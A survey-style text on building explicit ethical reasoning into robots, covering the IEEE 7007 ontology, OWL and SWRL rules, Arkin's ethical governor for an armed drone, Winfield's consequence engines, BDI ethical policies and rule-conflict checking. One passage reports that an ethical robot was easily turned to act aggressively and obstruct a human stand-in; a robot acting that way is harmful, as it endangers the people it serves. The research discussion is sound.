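$$\text{Area}(a) \wedge \text{unsafe}(a) \wedge \text{destination}(e,a) \wedge \text{constrains}(n,e) \rightarrow \text{activated}(n) \wedge \text{disabled}(e)$$

Here $a$ is any area, $e$ is the action of evacuating people, and $n$ is the prohibition on unsafe evacuation. Suppose the robot considers moving residents to a school that someone has recorded as unsafe. The school is an area, it is unsafe, it is the destination of the evacuation, and the prohibition constrains that evacuation. Because all four conditions hold, the reasoner adds to the ontology that the prohibition is activated and the evacuation is disabled.

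At this point, "disabled" is only a label. The planning software has to look it up and drop the plan. The human team can still take people to the school whatever the robot recommends.

The exact labels also matter. The condition in the prohibition is "unsafe", while the property recorded for Wobegon is "high risk". A person would assume that an area at high risk of flooding is an unsafe place to send evacuees, but the reasoner needs an axiom to that effect. Without one, the robot could recommend evacuating people into Wobegon while also sending emergency services there under the other norm. Engineers also need to create a separate action for each destination, because the rule disables a whole evacuation action if it has both a safe and an unsafe destination.

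The flood example is a conceptual mapping that shows engineers can express two norms in the standard's terms and translate them into languages that reasoners accept. No robot used the norms in a real or simulated flood, so the example provides no evidence that the recommendations would be good or arrive in time.

There is better evidence that OWL and SWRL can work together on robots' data. Zhai and colleagues used them in a European project on cooperating underwater vehicles. Their ontology covers communication, the environment, missions and the vehicles themselves, and rules can pick out a vehicle with enough energy for a mission or alert an operator to recall one in trouble. In their tests, the queries returned entirely correct results. These are operational rules, though, and what counts as a low battery is less open to dispute than what counts as an unsafe refuge.

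### Axioms that OWL cannot hold

IEEE 7007 states its axioms in the Common Logic Interchange Format, a notation for first-order logic, which can express statements about everything in a domain and any relation among those things. The standard also includes plain-English definitions and diagrams, but the axioms are the binding text. Robot developers are more likely to know OWL, which is less expressive. Houghtaling and colleagues report that the standard's concepts and relationships have OWL equivalents but some of its axioms do not. The working group's own OWL translation is therefore approximate.

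Consent, for example, is difficult to represent because the standard treats "consents to" as a relation among three things, whereas an OWL property connects only two. An engineer can get around this by making each consent an instance, with separate links to the patient, her medical record and the hospital that will use it. But somebody can then enter a consent and forget the link to the hospital. Under the open-world assumption, the reasoner won't report an error, even if an axiom requires every consent to have a recipient. It will infer that the consent has a recipient whose identity nobody has recorded.

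An OWL reasoner therefore checks a robot's ontology only against the axioms that were translated into OWL. Even if it finds no contradiction, the robot's data could still violate one of the omitted axioms. To claim that a system meets the full standard, the developer would need to test those axioms separately, with a first-order theorem prover or custom code.

### Exceptions and missing facts

SWRL, like OWL, is monotonic, which is a more serious limitation for ethical rules. As in classical logic, adding a fact or rule never removes an earlier conclusion, so SWRL lacks the main advantage of defeasible rules.

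Suppose every refuge the team can reach is somewhat unsafe, and water is already rising in the street where the residents are standing. The prohibition disables every evacuation, so the robot recommends none and the residents stay in the most dangerous place. The coordinator would want an exception that allows evacuation into an unsafe area when the present location is more dangerous. In defeasible logic, an engineer could add this as a stronger rule. In SWRL, the new rule would conclude that the evacuation is enabled while the old one still concludes that it is disabled. If an axiom makes the two states incompatible, the ontology becomes inconsistent and every statement follows from it. If there is no such axiom, the planner receives both labels and has no basis for choosing between them.

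The engineer could instead rewrite the original rule so that it applies only when the present location is less dangerous than the destination. But SWRL cannot express "unless there is a record that the street is worse", because under the open-world assumption a missing record does not mean that the street is no worse. The rule would need an explicit statement that the street is less dangerous. Early in a flood, nobody may have entered that statement, and the rule would then fail to block evacuations that it should block.

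A robot that uses monotonic reasoning can still respond to change. When the water recedes, the software can delete the fact that the school is unsafe and run the reasoner again. It must also delete anything it derived from that fact. If it stored "disabled" as a separate fact and doesn't delete it, the school stays off limits after the danger has passed.

Borboni, Pedrazzi and Zanoletti, in *Normative-Aware Ontology for Assistive Robotics*, propose a way of handling missing facts in home rehabilitation. Their design, which uses concepts from IEEE 7007, combines OWL and SWRL with SHACL, a language for checking whether data contain what they should. In one of their scenarios, a session led by a caregiver requires video:

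1. The OWL reasoner classifies the session as one that requires video.
2. SHACL looks for the patient's consent to video and finds none.
3. The software records this result as a piece of evidence.
4. A SWRL rule uses the evidence to conclude that the session breaks data protection law, and so prohibits it.

The third step solves the missing-record problem. SHACL checks for missing data under a closed-world assumption, and the software records any absence as a positive fact that an SWRL rule can use. The flood robot could similarly record "no proof of safety" for any refuge that nobody has inspected, and a rule could then block evacuation to it.

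The software repeats the whole process whenever the data change. In another scenario, it blocks a balance exercise until someone documents precautions such as a briefing on preventing falls. If the instructions for a caregiver's task lack some of the required usability evidence, SHACL returns only a warning, and the robot may proceed with extra help such as a guided tutorial.

Borboni and colleagues rank the sources of their rules, with binding law at the top. This ranking settles some conflicts, but they leave fuller defeasible reasoning to future work. They also did no tests on patients. A robot of this kind would depend heavily on its paperwork, and could cancel a useful session because a valid consent form had not yet reached it. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much the patient needs the session.

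### A vocabulary without norms

IEEE 7007 does not prescribe ethical norms or an ethical theory, so people had to choose the flood robot's obligation and prohibition for the example. The standard's terms could also express the rule "it is obligatory to film residents in the bath", which would be as well formed as any rule about evacuation.

This restraint is sensible because privacy law differs between countries and changes quickly, and because engineers, lawyers and ethicists from several continents are more likely to agree on what a norm is than on which norms are right. A shared vocabulary is useful even to people who disagree about what conduct is right. For example, an inspector could ask two manufacturers which norms constrain a given plan and get comparable answers.

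The drawback is that conformity to the standard gives the public little assurance about what a robot will do. Houghtaling and colleagues expect certification to require more than the ontology, including evidence of safety and security and a demonstration of the expected behaviour. They also expect applications to test the ontologies themselves. *Considerando aspectos éticos na construção de robôs* (Constantinopolos, 2024), an undergraduate thesis, presents one of the first applications, a tool in which users construct scenarios with the violation ontology, simulate them and inspect the relations between the parts. *Managing Safety and Ethical Norm Violations in Robotic Industrial Cells* (Barros, dos Reis and colleagues, 2025) describes a later system for factory robots. Its co-authors include Constantinopolos and Edson Prestes, who chaired the group that wrote the standard. Use by developers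 with no connection to that group would be a stronger sign that the vocabulary is clear.

### Who answers for a violation

The standard takes a position on one moral and legal question, because its axioms do not allow anyone to ascribe responsibility for a violation to an autonomous system that acted alone.

The violation ontology describes how someone is held responsible for breaking a norm. An ethical behaviour monitor, which can be a person or software, detects that an agent has broken a norm. Someone with authority then ascribes responsibility and has to justify it with grounds, such as what caused the violation and what each party knew, intended and had a duty to do. Houghtaling and colleagues imagine a care robot that dispenses medicine late. A human operator judges that this violates the norm against doing harm. If an incorrectly assembled part caused the delay, the authority might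 hold the company that designed the robot responsible, or might also include those who delivered and configured it.

The legal argument against blaming the robot is that robots have no legal personality, so nobody can sue or punish them. Companies aren't human either, but they can act in law because people work within them and represent them, which isn't true of a robot operating by itself. The moral argument is that a robot can't tell right from wrong and that no sanction would affect it. Houghtaling and colleagues add that people design, develop and deploy every such system, so one can always attribute the harm to people or companies.

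The last claim is the least secure. It works well for a badly assembled part, but less well if several companies each worked carefully and the harm came from an interaction that none of them could have foreseen. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. The standard's axioms can't close the gap, but they rule out blaming the machine, which would leave the patient with nobody to compensate her.

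Prestes and colleagues also describe an awkward exception to this position. An autonomous system can share responsibility for violating certain ethical norms, but never legal ones, if it belongs to a team directed by humans and its action caused the violation. But a robot that lacks moral agency when it works alone doesn't gain it by joining a team, and sanctions don't become more effective against it. The exception makes better sense as a record of which part of the team caused the harm. People who use the standard should then keep the robot's share of the blame from reducing anyone else's, or a manager could use it to reduce his own.

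### From a scan to a fact

In the flood example, the ontology already includes the fact that Wobegon is at high risk, but a working robot has to get many of its facts from sensors. Aguado and colleagues describe the basic step as turning a perceived quality, such as a temperature or an image, into a belief in the robot's model of the world. The belief is an instance, and once it has a class, every axiom and rule about that class applies to it.

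Nguyen, Pomarlan and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Actionable Robot Knowledge Bases by Combining 3D Scene Graphs*, built software for much of this process and used it to have a robot prepare breakfast. It works as follows:

1. The researchers identify and scan the objects in the room and reproduce them in a simulation.
2. The software stores the result as a scene graph, a structure that records each object's shape, position and joints, and which parts are attached to which.
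3. It takes each object's name and looks for a matching class. For a cereal box, it gives the phrase "a cereal box in a room" to a language tool, which tries to find an entry in DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia. If that fails, it compares the name with words associated with household concepts.
4. A person can review the suggested classes in a web browser, adding or removing labels.
5. The software exports the labelled objects as instances in a knowledge graph, and a reasoner answers the robot's questions from it.

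The questions include which objects the robot needs for breakfast, where to find them and where to grip them. In the demonstration, the task consisted of fetching milk, cereal and a bowl. The team simulated the robot's movements and then ran them on a real robot.

An object's class gives the robot information that its sensors did not. If the scene contains a cereal box but no separate object for the cereal, the reasoner still identifies the box as a source of food, because the ontology records that such boxes typically contain cereal. This is useful for ethical rules because a robot that recognises a medicine bottle can apply its rules about medicine without seeing a tablet.

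This system classifies an object by its name, not its appearance. Nguyen and colleagues assume that names will be informative, because people have to work with them, and that the robot has access to all data about its environment. They report no error rate for the labels. A care robot would often have less information, since residents move furniture, close doors and put things in the wrong containers.

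### When the label is wrong

If the software labels a bathroom as a storeroom, the robot keeps its camera on, because the rule and the axiom that together forbid filming in bathrooms don't apply to storerooms. This happens even though the rule and the axiom are both correct and the reasoner has made no logical error.

Nguyen and colleagues note, as an advantage over language models, that their reasoner always gives the same output for the same input. That consistency makes errors easier to trace, and correcting one label corrects every conclusion that depends on it. But until someone corrects the label, the robot will film in that bathroom on every visit, whereas a confused human carer would probably notice the bath.

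Errors about contents are harder to spot. Many people keep sewing needles in an old biscuit tin. A robot that relies on what such tins usually contain could bring the needles to a hungry resident with dementia, even though it identified the tin correctly. It would be prudent to require the robot to check the contents, rather than assume the usual ones, whenever a person might swallow them.

Labels can also go out of date without any visible change. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a robot must reclassify food as waste once it expires. Medicine expires too, and if nobody has updated its label, a rule that requires the robot to deliver a dose on time will make it deliver an expired one. The software also has to remove the old class. If it only adds "waste" to an object labelled "food", and an axiom makes the two classes incompatible, the reasoner will find a contradiction. The contradiction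 at least serves as a warning, but such axioms can't catch a single plausible label that is false.

Cameras add the problem of doubt. An image classifier might estimate a 10% chance that a room is a bathroom, but OWL, as Zhai and colleagues note, cannot represent statistical uncertainty. Somebody has to choose the probability at which the software records the room as private. Let $p$ be the probability that the room is private, $H$ the harm of filming in a private room, and $L$ the loss from switching off the camera in an ordinary one. If the aim is to minimise expected harm, the robot should treat the room as private when

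$$pH > (1-p)L, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad p > \frac{L}{H+L}$$

If wrongly filming is 19 times as bad as wrongly switching off, the robot should turn the camera off when the chance that filming is wrong exceeds 1/20, so a 10% chance is enough. A designer who sets the threshold at 50% because it looks neutral is treating the two mistakes as equally bad. Although the rulebook states the prohibition on filming as absolute, the robot still risks violating someone's privacy whenever it enters a room and keeps filming because the chance is below the threshold.

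After such a mistake, the robot could truthfully explain that it filmed because the room was labelled a storeroom. This would help an investigator only if the explanation included the label's source, which the standard's provenance class is meant to record. She could then find out whether a person had approved the label, software had inferred it from a name, or the home had converted the room without telling anyone. If nobody had reviewed the label, she would still need to find the people who decided that no review was needed, because the standard does not let her hold the robot alone responsible.

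## Where in the robot does the ethical reasoning take place?

In the flood example, the reasoner could label an evacuation "disabled", but the label had no effect until the planning software looked it up. Any robot with explicit rules needs a component that checks them before the robot acts, and its designers have to decide where to put that component and what it can do. A component that can only reject proposed actions can prevent the robot from doing harm but can't make it help anyone.

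Suppose a care robot is carrying a tablet along a corridor while a resident with dementia walks towards an open stairwell. The robot's controller, the software that pursues its goals, proposes to continue the delivery. Continuing wouldn't itself injure her, but she is about to fall, and the robot is close enough to block her path.

Most controllers fit a three-layer model. The top layer sets goals, such as delivering a tablet to room 14, the middle layer breaks them into tasks, such as following the corridor, and the bottom layer turns the tasks into movements. In *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) add a fourth layer that checks the output of the other three. They accept that human ethical decisions most likely use the same mental machinery as other decisions, but they prefer a separate layer because it can catch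 a bad action just before the robot carries it out and because engineers can inspect it separately from the rest of the software.

Engineers have built this layer in several ways, and the resident's chances depend on which one her robot has.

### The ethical governor

*Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) notes that researchers generally credit Ronald Arkin's group at the Georgia Institute of Technology with the first implemented ethical reasoning in a machine. In 2009 the group described an ethical governor for an armed drone, a component that checks the controller's proposed actions and blocks any that break its constraints. It sits between the controller and the hardware that moves the aircraft and releases its weapons. It is named after the mechanical governor on James Watt's steam engine.

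The governor examines only lethal actions. When the controller proposes an attack, the process runs as follows:

1. The governor turns sensor readings, target information and mission data into logical assertions, such as "the target is within the kill zone", the area where the mission permits attacks. It does this afresh for every proposal.
2. It retrieves the active constraints from memory and evaluates them against the assertions.
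3. If any prohibition comes out true, it suppresses the attack.
4. If no prohibition is true, it checks the obligations. At least one has to be true, or it suppresses the attack.
5. If the attack passes both tests, it searches for a weapon and a release position that keep harm to bystanders and buildings within a set limit. If it finds none, it suppresses the attack.

Let $F$ be the set of active prohibitions and $O$ the set of active obligations. An attack passes steps 3 and 4 if and only if

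$$\Big(\bigwedge_{c \in F} \neg c\Big) \wedge \Big(\bigvee_{c \in O} c\Big)$$

This default is restrictive because an attack that no rule mentions doesn't go ahead. An obligation in the governor is, unusually, a condition on an attack that the controller has already proposed. If the controller proposes nothing, the governor never checks whether the drone ought to act. In deontic logic, by contrast, a drone with an obligation to attack would violate it by holding fire.

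Each constraint is a record with several fields. The table shows the group's example, a prohibition taken from the laws of war.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Type | Prohibition |
| Origin | Laws of war |
| Active | Yes |
| Brief description | Cultural proximity prohibition |
| Full description | A passage barring attacks on cultural property, such as religious buildings |
| Logical form | The target is identified and is close to a cultural landmark |

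A classification field also lets the governor order constraints by class, such as proportionality. The descriptions do not affect the decision but help a human operator see why the governor blocked an attack. The governor keeps the rules for a particular mission in short-term memory and the laws of war in long-term memory, where the design requires two-key permission for any change.

Arkin's group tested the governor in simulation. They set the controller to propose an attack on every enemy target it identified, so that the governor would have attacks to check. In one of the two scenarios they described in detail, enemy soldiers attend a funeral in a cemetery inside a kill zone. The cemetery counts as a cultural landmark, so the prohibition in the table applies. The governor suppresses the attack and reports the reason to the planning software.

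In the other scenario, the drone finds an enemy convoy near a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a stationary taxi. No prohibition applies at first, and a mission rule requires attacks on convoys. The governor rejects a release position that would damage the hospital and finds one that spares both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi. It accepts that risk based on a table that sets the acceptable collateral damage for each of five levels of military importance. The designers invented the table's values for the demonstration.

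The second scenario shows that the governor can modify an attack as well as stop it. Both scenarios show that the software applied its constraints as intended, but neither is evidence that the constraints were right, and the taxi's occupants could reasonably question the table.

If the care robot had a governor with the same logic, the governor would approve the delivery, because continuing breaks no prohibition and the dose that is due makes an obligation true, and the resident would fall. The designers could prohibit the robot from continuing a task while someone nearby is in danger, but then the governor would block the delivery and the robot would stand still while she fell. The planning software might then propose a rescue, which the governor could not do itself. But if the governor also had a simple ban on getting in residents' way, it would block the rescue too.

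### Can the governor trust its evidence?

The governor can apply its rules correctly only if the assertions are true, and people and buildings are hard to identify on a battlefield. Arkin's group called accurate target identification a major assumption of their research. Dennis and Fisher point out that the case studies supplied the necessary information up front. The simulations therefore tested how the governor uses correct information, but not whether a drone could obtain it.

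The group replied that they believed such accuracy would eventually be possible, and that the governor provides a basis for acting ethically on the information once a machine has it. In their design, the drone's perception system also attaches a degree of certainty to each classification, and every mission has a threshold for each class of target. If the certainty is below the threshold, the drone may not attack, though it could manoeuvre to get a better look.

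This is a reasonable way to divide up a research problem, but it is a weak argument for using the system. A threshold helps only when the perception system reports low confidence, so it would not catch a wedding party misclassified as a group of fighters with very high confidence.

Missing evidence is also dangerous. The prohibition in the table requires an assertion that the target is near a landmark. If the drone's map omits the cemetery, nothing generates that assertion, and the prohibition presumably evaluates to false. This is the closed-world assumption again, and here it makes an attack more likely. Missing evidence for an obligation is safer, because the governor then suppresses the attack.

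### A governor that speaks up

Shim and Arkin later adapted the governor to healthcare, as Dennis and Fisher summarise. People with Parkinson's disease often lose control of their facial muscles, so a caregiver may miss the cues that a face normally provides, which can lead to stigma and worse care. The governor monitors the conversation between patient and caregiver, turns cues such as raised voices into logical assertions, and uses rules to select a response, such as a remark or a gesture.

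The healthcare governor can start an action. It intervenes only when a rule applies, but it doesn't need a controller to propose anything first. The drone's governor follows the same sequence of evidence and then rules, but its designers put it where it can only block or modify attacks. The healthcare governor also has more time to reason, since a tense conversation rarely needs a response within half a second. It still depends on its evidence, which can be misleading, as when a caregiver raises her voice because the patient is hard of hearing.

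### The consequence engine

A consequence engine simulates the outcomes of possible actions and ranks them by safety or ethical rules. The one Winfield, Blum and Liu built in *Towards an Ethical Robot* (2014) contains a simulation of the robot, its surroundings and anyone moving nearby. In their example, a robot and a human are both near a hole. The engine simulates each of the robot's options and scores the danger to each party from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal).

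| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to human | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 | The human falls into the hole |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 | The robot may collide with the human |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The human falls into the hole |

If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the engine selects the actions that are safe for the robot. Otherwise it selects whatever is least dangerous for the human. Here it selects "ahead and right", accepting a low-speed collision to prevent a fall. The same rule applies to the resident in the corridor. She will fall if the robot delivers the tablet or stands still, so it steps into her path.

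Under this rule, any improvement in the human's score outweighs any danger to the robot, so the engine would wreck the robot to reduce her danger from 2 to 1. The rule also doesn't account for her reasons for walking that way.

Winfield and colleagues tested the engine on e-pucks, which are small wheeled robots. One had the engine, and the others stood in for humans and couldn't detect the hole. The simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so each half-second cycle allowed 300 seconds of simulation, enough to look 10 seconds ahead for about 30 actions. Each action meant driving to a different point on a grid.

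Vanderelst and Winfield then used NAO humanoid robots, with Asimov's laws as a test code because they are simple and well known. *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind* (Winfield, 2018) reports further NAO trials with two stand-ins in danger.

| Robot | Situation | Trials | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-puck | Alone near the hole | Several | Always avoided it |
| e-puck | One stand-in heading for the hole | Several | Always diverted the stand-in |
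| e-puck | Two stand-ins heading for the hole | 33 | Saved at least one in about 58% of trials and both in 9% |
| NAO | Alone in danger, no order | 5 | Went to the safe place instead of its original goal |
| NAO | Ordered to a dangerous place | 5 | Obeyed |
| NAO | One stand-in heading for danger | 5 | Intercepted the stand-in |
| NAO | One stand-in heading for danger, robot ordered elsewhere | 5 | Intercepted first, then obeyed |
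| NAO | Two stand-ins heading for danger | 5 | Switched from one to the other in 3 trials |

The trials with one stand-in show that a robot with a consequence engine can leave its own task to help someone. With two stand-ins, the robot did much worse, saving neither in about 14 of the 33 e-puck trials. Both stand-ins started at the same distance from the hole, and the robot had no rule for choosing between them. It re-evaluated its choice twice a second and could keep switching between them until it was too late to save either. When it did save one, chance had usually determined which, because small differences in starting time or position made one stand-in appear to be in danger first. The NAO robot re-evaluated about once a second and had the same problem, and Winfield calls it "pathologically indecisive".

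Winfield and colleagues left out a tie-breaking rule because they thought ethics, not engineering, should determine it. That is a sensible reason not to favour one person over another, but it doesn't justify letting the robot waver between them. If the robot had picked one of the two stand-ins at random at the start and stuck with that choice, it would have treated them equally and probably saved at least one of them more often.

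### What the trials took for granted

In these experiments, as in the drone simulations, the robot was given most of its facts. Cameras around the arena tracked every robot's position, and the designers specified which places were dangerous. The e-pucks' hole existed only in software. Interception was also easier because the NAO rescuer could walk at about 8 centimetres a second and the stand-in at about 3, whereas a care robot may have to catch up with someone faster than itself.

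The designers also chose what counted as safe. Vanderelst and Winfield calculated the stand-in's safety from its predicted final distance $d$ from the danger, in metres:

$$I(d) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(d - 0.25)}}$$

The robot considered orders and its own safety only if $I(d)$ was above 0.75, a threshold reached at a distance of about 36 centimetres. Vanderelst and Winfield say they chose the curve's parameters arbitrarily and that other values gave similar results. Arbitrary parameters are fine for a demonstration, but an unsteady resident would not be safe 36 centimetres from a stairwell.

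Predicting people is harder still. The simulated human walks in a straight line and stops when the robot comes close. The stand-ins were programmed to behave the same way and differed only by small errors in their movement. In a separate experiment that Winfield describes, two robots with consequence engines walked towards each other. They passed without trouble in four of five runs, but in the other, each predicted that the other would keep going straight, and they turned into each other's path. Real people also anticipate what others will do, so a resident might try to dodge the robot that is trying to save her.

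She might also know about the stairs and want to use them. In some trials, the NAO robot first called out "danger!" If the stand-in replied that it understood, the robot stopped treating it as unaware of the danger and let it walk on. This is a simple and attractive way to respect autonomy, but it works less well for a resident with dementia, who may say she has understood when she hasn't.

Simulation is also limited in the kinds of harm it can predict. Dennis and Fisher argue that it suits physical safety but is not effective for identifying risks to someone's free will and autonomy. They also doubt that it could handle privacy within a family or among health workers. The care robot could use simulation to predict that the resident will reach the stairs in four seconds, but probably not to predict whether she would feel betrayed if it told the nurse about her medicine.

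### Where the rescue comes from

A consequence engine can select a rescue only if its list of options includes one. The e-puck's list covered a grid of nearby points, so at least one was likely to be useful. This approach doesn't scale well, because a humanoid robot in a care home has far too many possible actions to simulate them all.

The NAO's list was shorter, with the two target locations and three points on the stand-in's predicted path, minus any that the robot couldn't reach in time. The controller supplied those three points, although it didn't need them to reach its own goal. Dennis and Fisher observe that the controller was therefore already using ethical considerations implicitly. In effect, the designers had thought of the rescue, and the ethical layer selected it as the best option.

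With an ordinary delivery controller, the list of actions might contain only "continue", "slow down" and "stop". The engine would simulate all three, predict that the resident falls each time, and select whichever was safest for the robot.

### A BDI agent with an ethical policy

A BDI agent is a program that selects plans based on explicit beliefs (information about the world, which may be wrong), desires (long-term goals) and intentions (the goals it is actively pursuing). Its rules specify which beliefs and goals lead to which actions, so an engineer can trace a choice back to its reasons. Both this tracing and formal verification are harder with a consequence engine that adds several considerations into one score.

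*Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) uses such an agent for ethical decisions in uncrewed aircraft. The agent's ethical policy is a pair $\langle E, \geq \rangle$, where $E$ is a finite set of principles and $\geq$ ranks them by how bad it is to violate each one. The ranking covers every pair of principles, though two can be equally serious. A separate planner proposes plans and labels each with the principles it would violate. The agent prefers plans that violate fewer and less serious principles.

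Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe an emergency landing in which the worst violation is harming people, followed by harming animals, damaging the aircraft and damaging property.

| Landing place | Principle violated |
|---|---|
| Empty field | None |
| Empty public road | Do not damage property |
| Field with overhead power lines | Do not damage property |
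| Field with people in it | Do not harm people |

The agent chooses the empty field if it is available. If not, it chooses the road or the field with power lines, which this policy ranks equally. It lands among people only if there is nowhere else. A governor that absolutely banned each violation would reject every landing place except the empty field, so the aircraft would have no permitted place to land when that field was unavailable. An ordered policy always yields a choice because it compares the options with one another rather than with a fixed standard.

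The aircraft's agent applies its policy only in exceptional circumstances. Its designers assumed that testing or verification could make normal operation ethical, and that the agent would be needed when an unexpected event forced the planner to improvise. This saves time, but it requires a way to recognise exceptional circumstances. The care robot, for example, won't notice the resident if it waits for its own task to fail, because its delivery is going well.

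Even if the agent runs, it can only rank the options the planner gives it. Suppose a person is about to fall and the planner offers only "continue" and "stop", both of which violate the principle against letting people come to harm. The agent will still pick one of them, and the person will fall.

### Asking for a better plan

Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* (2019), addressed this problem by combining a BDI agent with a consequence engine and giving the ethical layer its own planner. In the corridor, it would work like this:

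1. The controller proposes its usual tasks, and the layer simulates each one.
2. If every task leaves the resident too close to the stairwell, the agent adds the belief that it needs new tasks. This belief triggers the planner.
3. The planner proposes three points on her predicted path. The first is the earliest point that the robot can reach before her, and the others are further along.
4. The layer simulates these tasks too, and the agent compares all the candidates. It considers her safety first, then any order the robot has received, then the robot's own safety.
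5. The robot goes to the best point and she stops, or so the simulation predicts.

The comparison is less blunt than the e-puck's rule. In most of the experiments, the threshold for danger was 1.5 metres, so two tasks that keep the human 2 and 3 metres away are equally good for her. The robot can then consider its orders and its own safety when choosing between them.

Bremner and colleagues ran five experiments with NAO robots and reported one representative trial of each. In the first four, the robot avoided danger when nobody needed it, obeyed an order to go somewhere dangerous, intercepted a stand-in, and intercepted a stand-in before carrying out an order. In the interception trials, the robot arrived from the side because it predicted walking times inaccurately, but it still reached the stand-in because it replanned frequently.

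For the fifth experiment, the researchers added a low-priority rule to prefer a longer wait at the meeting point when the human is far from danger. The robot then chose a later point and met the stand-in directly on its path. The extra time made up for prediction errors but let the stand-in get closer to the danger. To make the rule work in a small arena, they had to reduce the danger threshold to 1 metre. A care home would face the same choice between intervening early and leaving a margin for error.

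The layer also includes a log, which Bremner and colleagues call an ethical black box, after the flight recorder. It records the agent's beliefs, the options it compared, their scores and the rules it used. If the robot abandoned a delivery, an investigator could see from the log that it had predicted a fall, and check whether the prediction was sensible.

This is the clearest example among these designs of a robot whose ethical layer starts a needed action by itself. But its planner has only a fixed procedure for intercepting someone, so it can't plan to close the door to the stairs or call a nurse unless somebody programs those options. Bremner and colleagues say the procedure does not generalise well, and suggest that machine learning could search for better plans in future.

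### Should the ethical layer be able to start things?

Bremner and colleagues argue that a robot's ethical reasoning should lead it to prevent harm as well as avoid causing it. Asimov's first law also requires both. This seems right for the resident by the stairs, because a robot that could easily stop her from falling but does nothing hasn't met a reasonable standard of care.

An ethical layer that can start actions can also start harmful ones. The layer in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2016) can prevent or enforce an action, and Winfield reports that it was surprisingly easy to turn an ethical robot into one that behaves competitively or aggressively towards a human stand-in. The parts that predict where a person is going and select a response can be used to obstruct her as well as rescue her. A faulty layer that can only block actions could still cause serious harm, for instance by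 stopping a robot from delivering insulin, but it couldn't make the robot pursue anyone.

A robot that acts on its own initiative can also be intrusive. In their 2018 survey, Dennis and Fisher consider a robot in the home of someone who smokes. They suggest that it might check that he understands the risks and, if he does, leave him alone. A robot that may intervene therefore needs to find out what people want, whereas one that only vetoes its own actions often doesn't need to ask.

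For a care home, a sensible compromise would be to let the ethical layer start a short list of actions that people have approved beforehand, such as calling out, alerting staff and standing in front of a hazard. The fixed procedure used by Bremner and colleagues is already close to this. Its inability to devise new actions may seem limiting in a research robot, but it could help keep frail residents safe.

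Permission to act doesn't guarantee that the robot will act, however. Dennis and Fisher's 2024 paper describes a smart home agent that could turn on the lights, start an evacuation, or do both. There was a fire in the dark, so the designers expected the agent to do both. They had programmed it with the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic theology that forbids using a bad consequence as the means to a good one. They had also given "lights on" a value of −1, because it uses electricity, and "people are safe" a value of 10.

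The residents needed light to find their way out, so having the lights on was a slightly bad consequence that served as the means to a very good one, and the principle ruled it out. The house did not evacuate anyone, because it was avoiding electricity use that was weighted at a tenth of their safety. The researchers who built the system couldn't at first agree on how to fix it. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the electricity use as a side effect of the lights being on, which would let the house turn them on and evacuate everyone.

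## What should the robot do when its rules conflict?

The smart home that left its residents in a fire did so because of its principle for weighing good consequences against bad ones. Most robots with explicit rules will eventually need some principle of this kind, because people write rules one at a time but several can apply at once. A rule conflict occurs when no available action satisfies every rule that applies. The best remedy depends on the source of the conflict, and the robot that brings a resident her medicine could face conflicts from at least four sources.

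### Where conflicts come from

Two rules may contradict each other. One requires the medicine robot to report a skipped dose to the care worker, and another forbids it to disobey the resident, who has asked it to keep quiet. Because the same act is both required and forbidden, someone has to change the rules or rank them, and a faster robot or a larger staff wouldn't help.

Two duties may be compatible as written but impossible to carry out together. Suppose two residents on different floors each need a pill at eight o'clock, and the home has one robot. A second robot would remove the conflict, as would a rule that allows ten minutes' delay. A program that compares only the wording of the rules won't find this conflict, because whether the robot can reach both residents on time depends on the length of the corridors and the speed of the lift.

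Some conflicts appear only when the ontology shows that two terms overlap. Take the rules "enter every refusal in the care record" and "do not tell the nurse about a refusal if the resident objects". Although they mention different actions, they conflict if an axiom classifies an entry in a record that the nurse reads as a way of telling her. The reasoner can then derive that the required entry is also forbidden when the resident objects. An engineer should resolve this by changing the rules. Deleting the axiom would hide the contradiction, but the nurse would still read the record, and the robot would break the second rule without detecting it.

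The rules may also forbid every option even though no two of them contradict each other. Suppose the resident refuses a dose she urgently needs. The robot can force her to take it, hide it in her yoghurt, tell the nurse against her wishes, or leave. Its rules forbid force, deception, breaches of confidence and abandoning an urgent dose. Any three of these rules would allow one of the actions, but all four together allow none. The conflict would end if the robot had another option that no rule forbids, such as persuading her.

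In the scheme of Sileno and Zurek, the robot's acceptable region is then empty. Let $AR_i(s)$ be the set of actions that source $i$ of norms, such as the law or the home's own policy, accepts in situation $s$. The sources conflict when no action belongs to all of these sets:

$$\bigcap_i AR_i(s) = \varnothing$$

Sileno and Zurek point out that inaction is also a decision, so a robot that freezes has in effect chosen to leave. They propose that the robot add overriding rules for the situation until at least one action is acceptable, using values to guide which norm to override. For example, an override might apply only if it prevents more than a certain amount of harm. They don't specify how the robot should choose.

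### Finding conflicts before deployment

It is better to find conflicts between rules before a robot is deployed than while it is assisting a resident. Calinescu and colleagues describe two complementary tools that check SLEEC rules, the "when ... then ... unless" rules that lawyers and carers can write.

SLEEC-TK translates the rules into a notation that describes processes in discrete time steps, then uses a model checker to search the possible sequences of events and compare the rules in pairs. Two rules conflict if no robot could always obey both. A rule is redundant if obeying another rule always means obeying it too. For example, if one rule gives the robot ten minutes to report a refusal and another gives it an hour, the second is redundant. This is harmless unless somebody later relaxes the first rule and forgets that the second still applies.

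Calinescu and colleagues demonstrate a conflict with two rules for their home-help robot:

- When the smoke alarm sounds, call emergency support within two minutes.
- When a person is on the floor, call emergency support within four minutes, unless the person does not assent, in which case do not call within four minutes.

Suppose a resident falls at noon and refuses help, and the smoke alarm sounds at 12:01. The alarm rule requires a call by 12:03, but the fall rule forbids one until 12:04. Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the ban to one minute, which always leaves time for the call.

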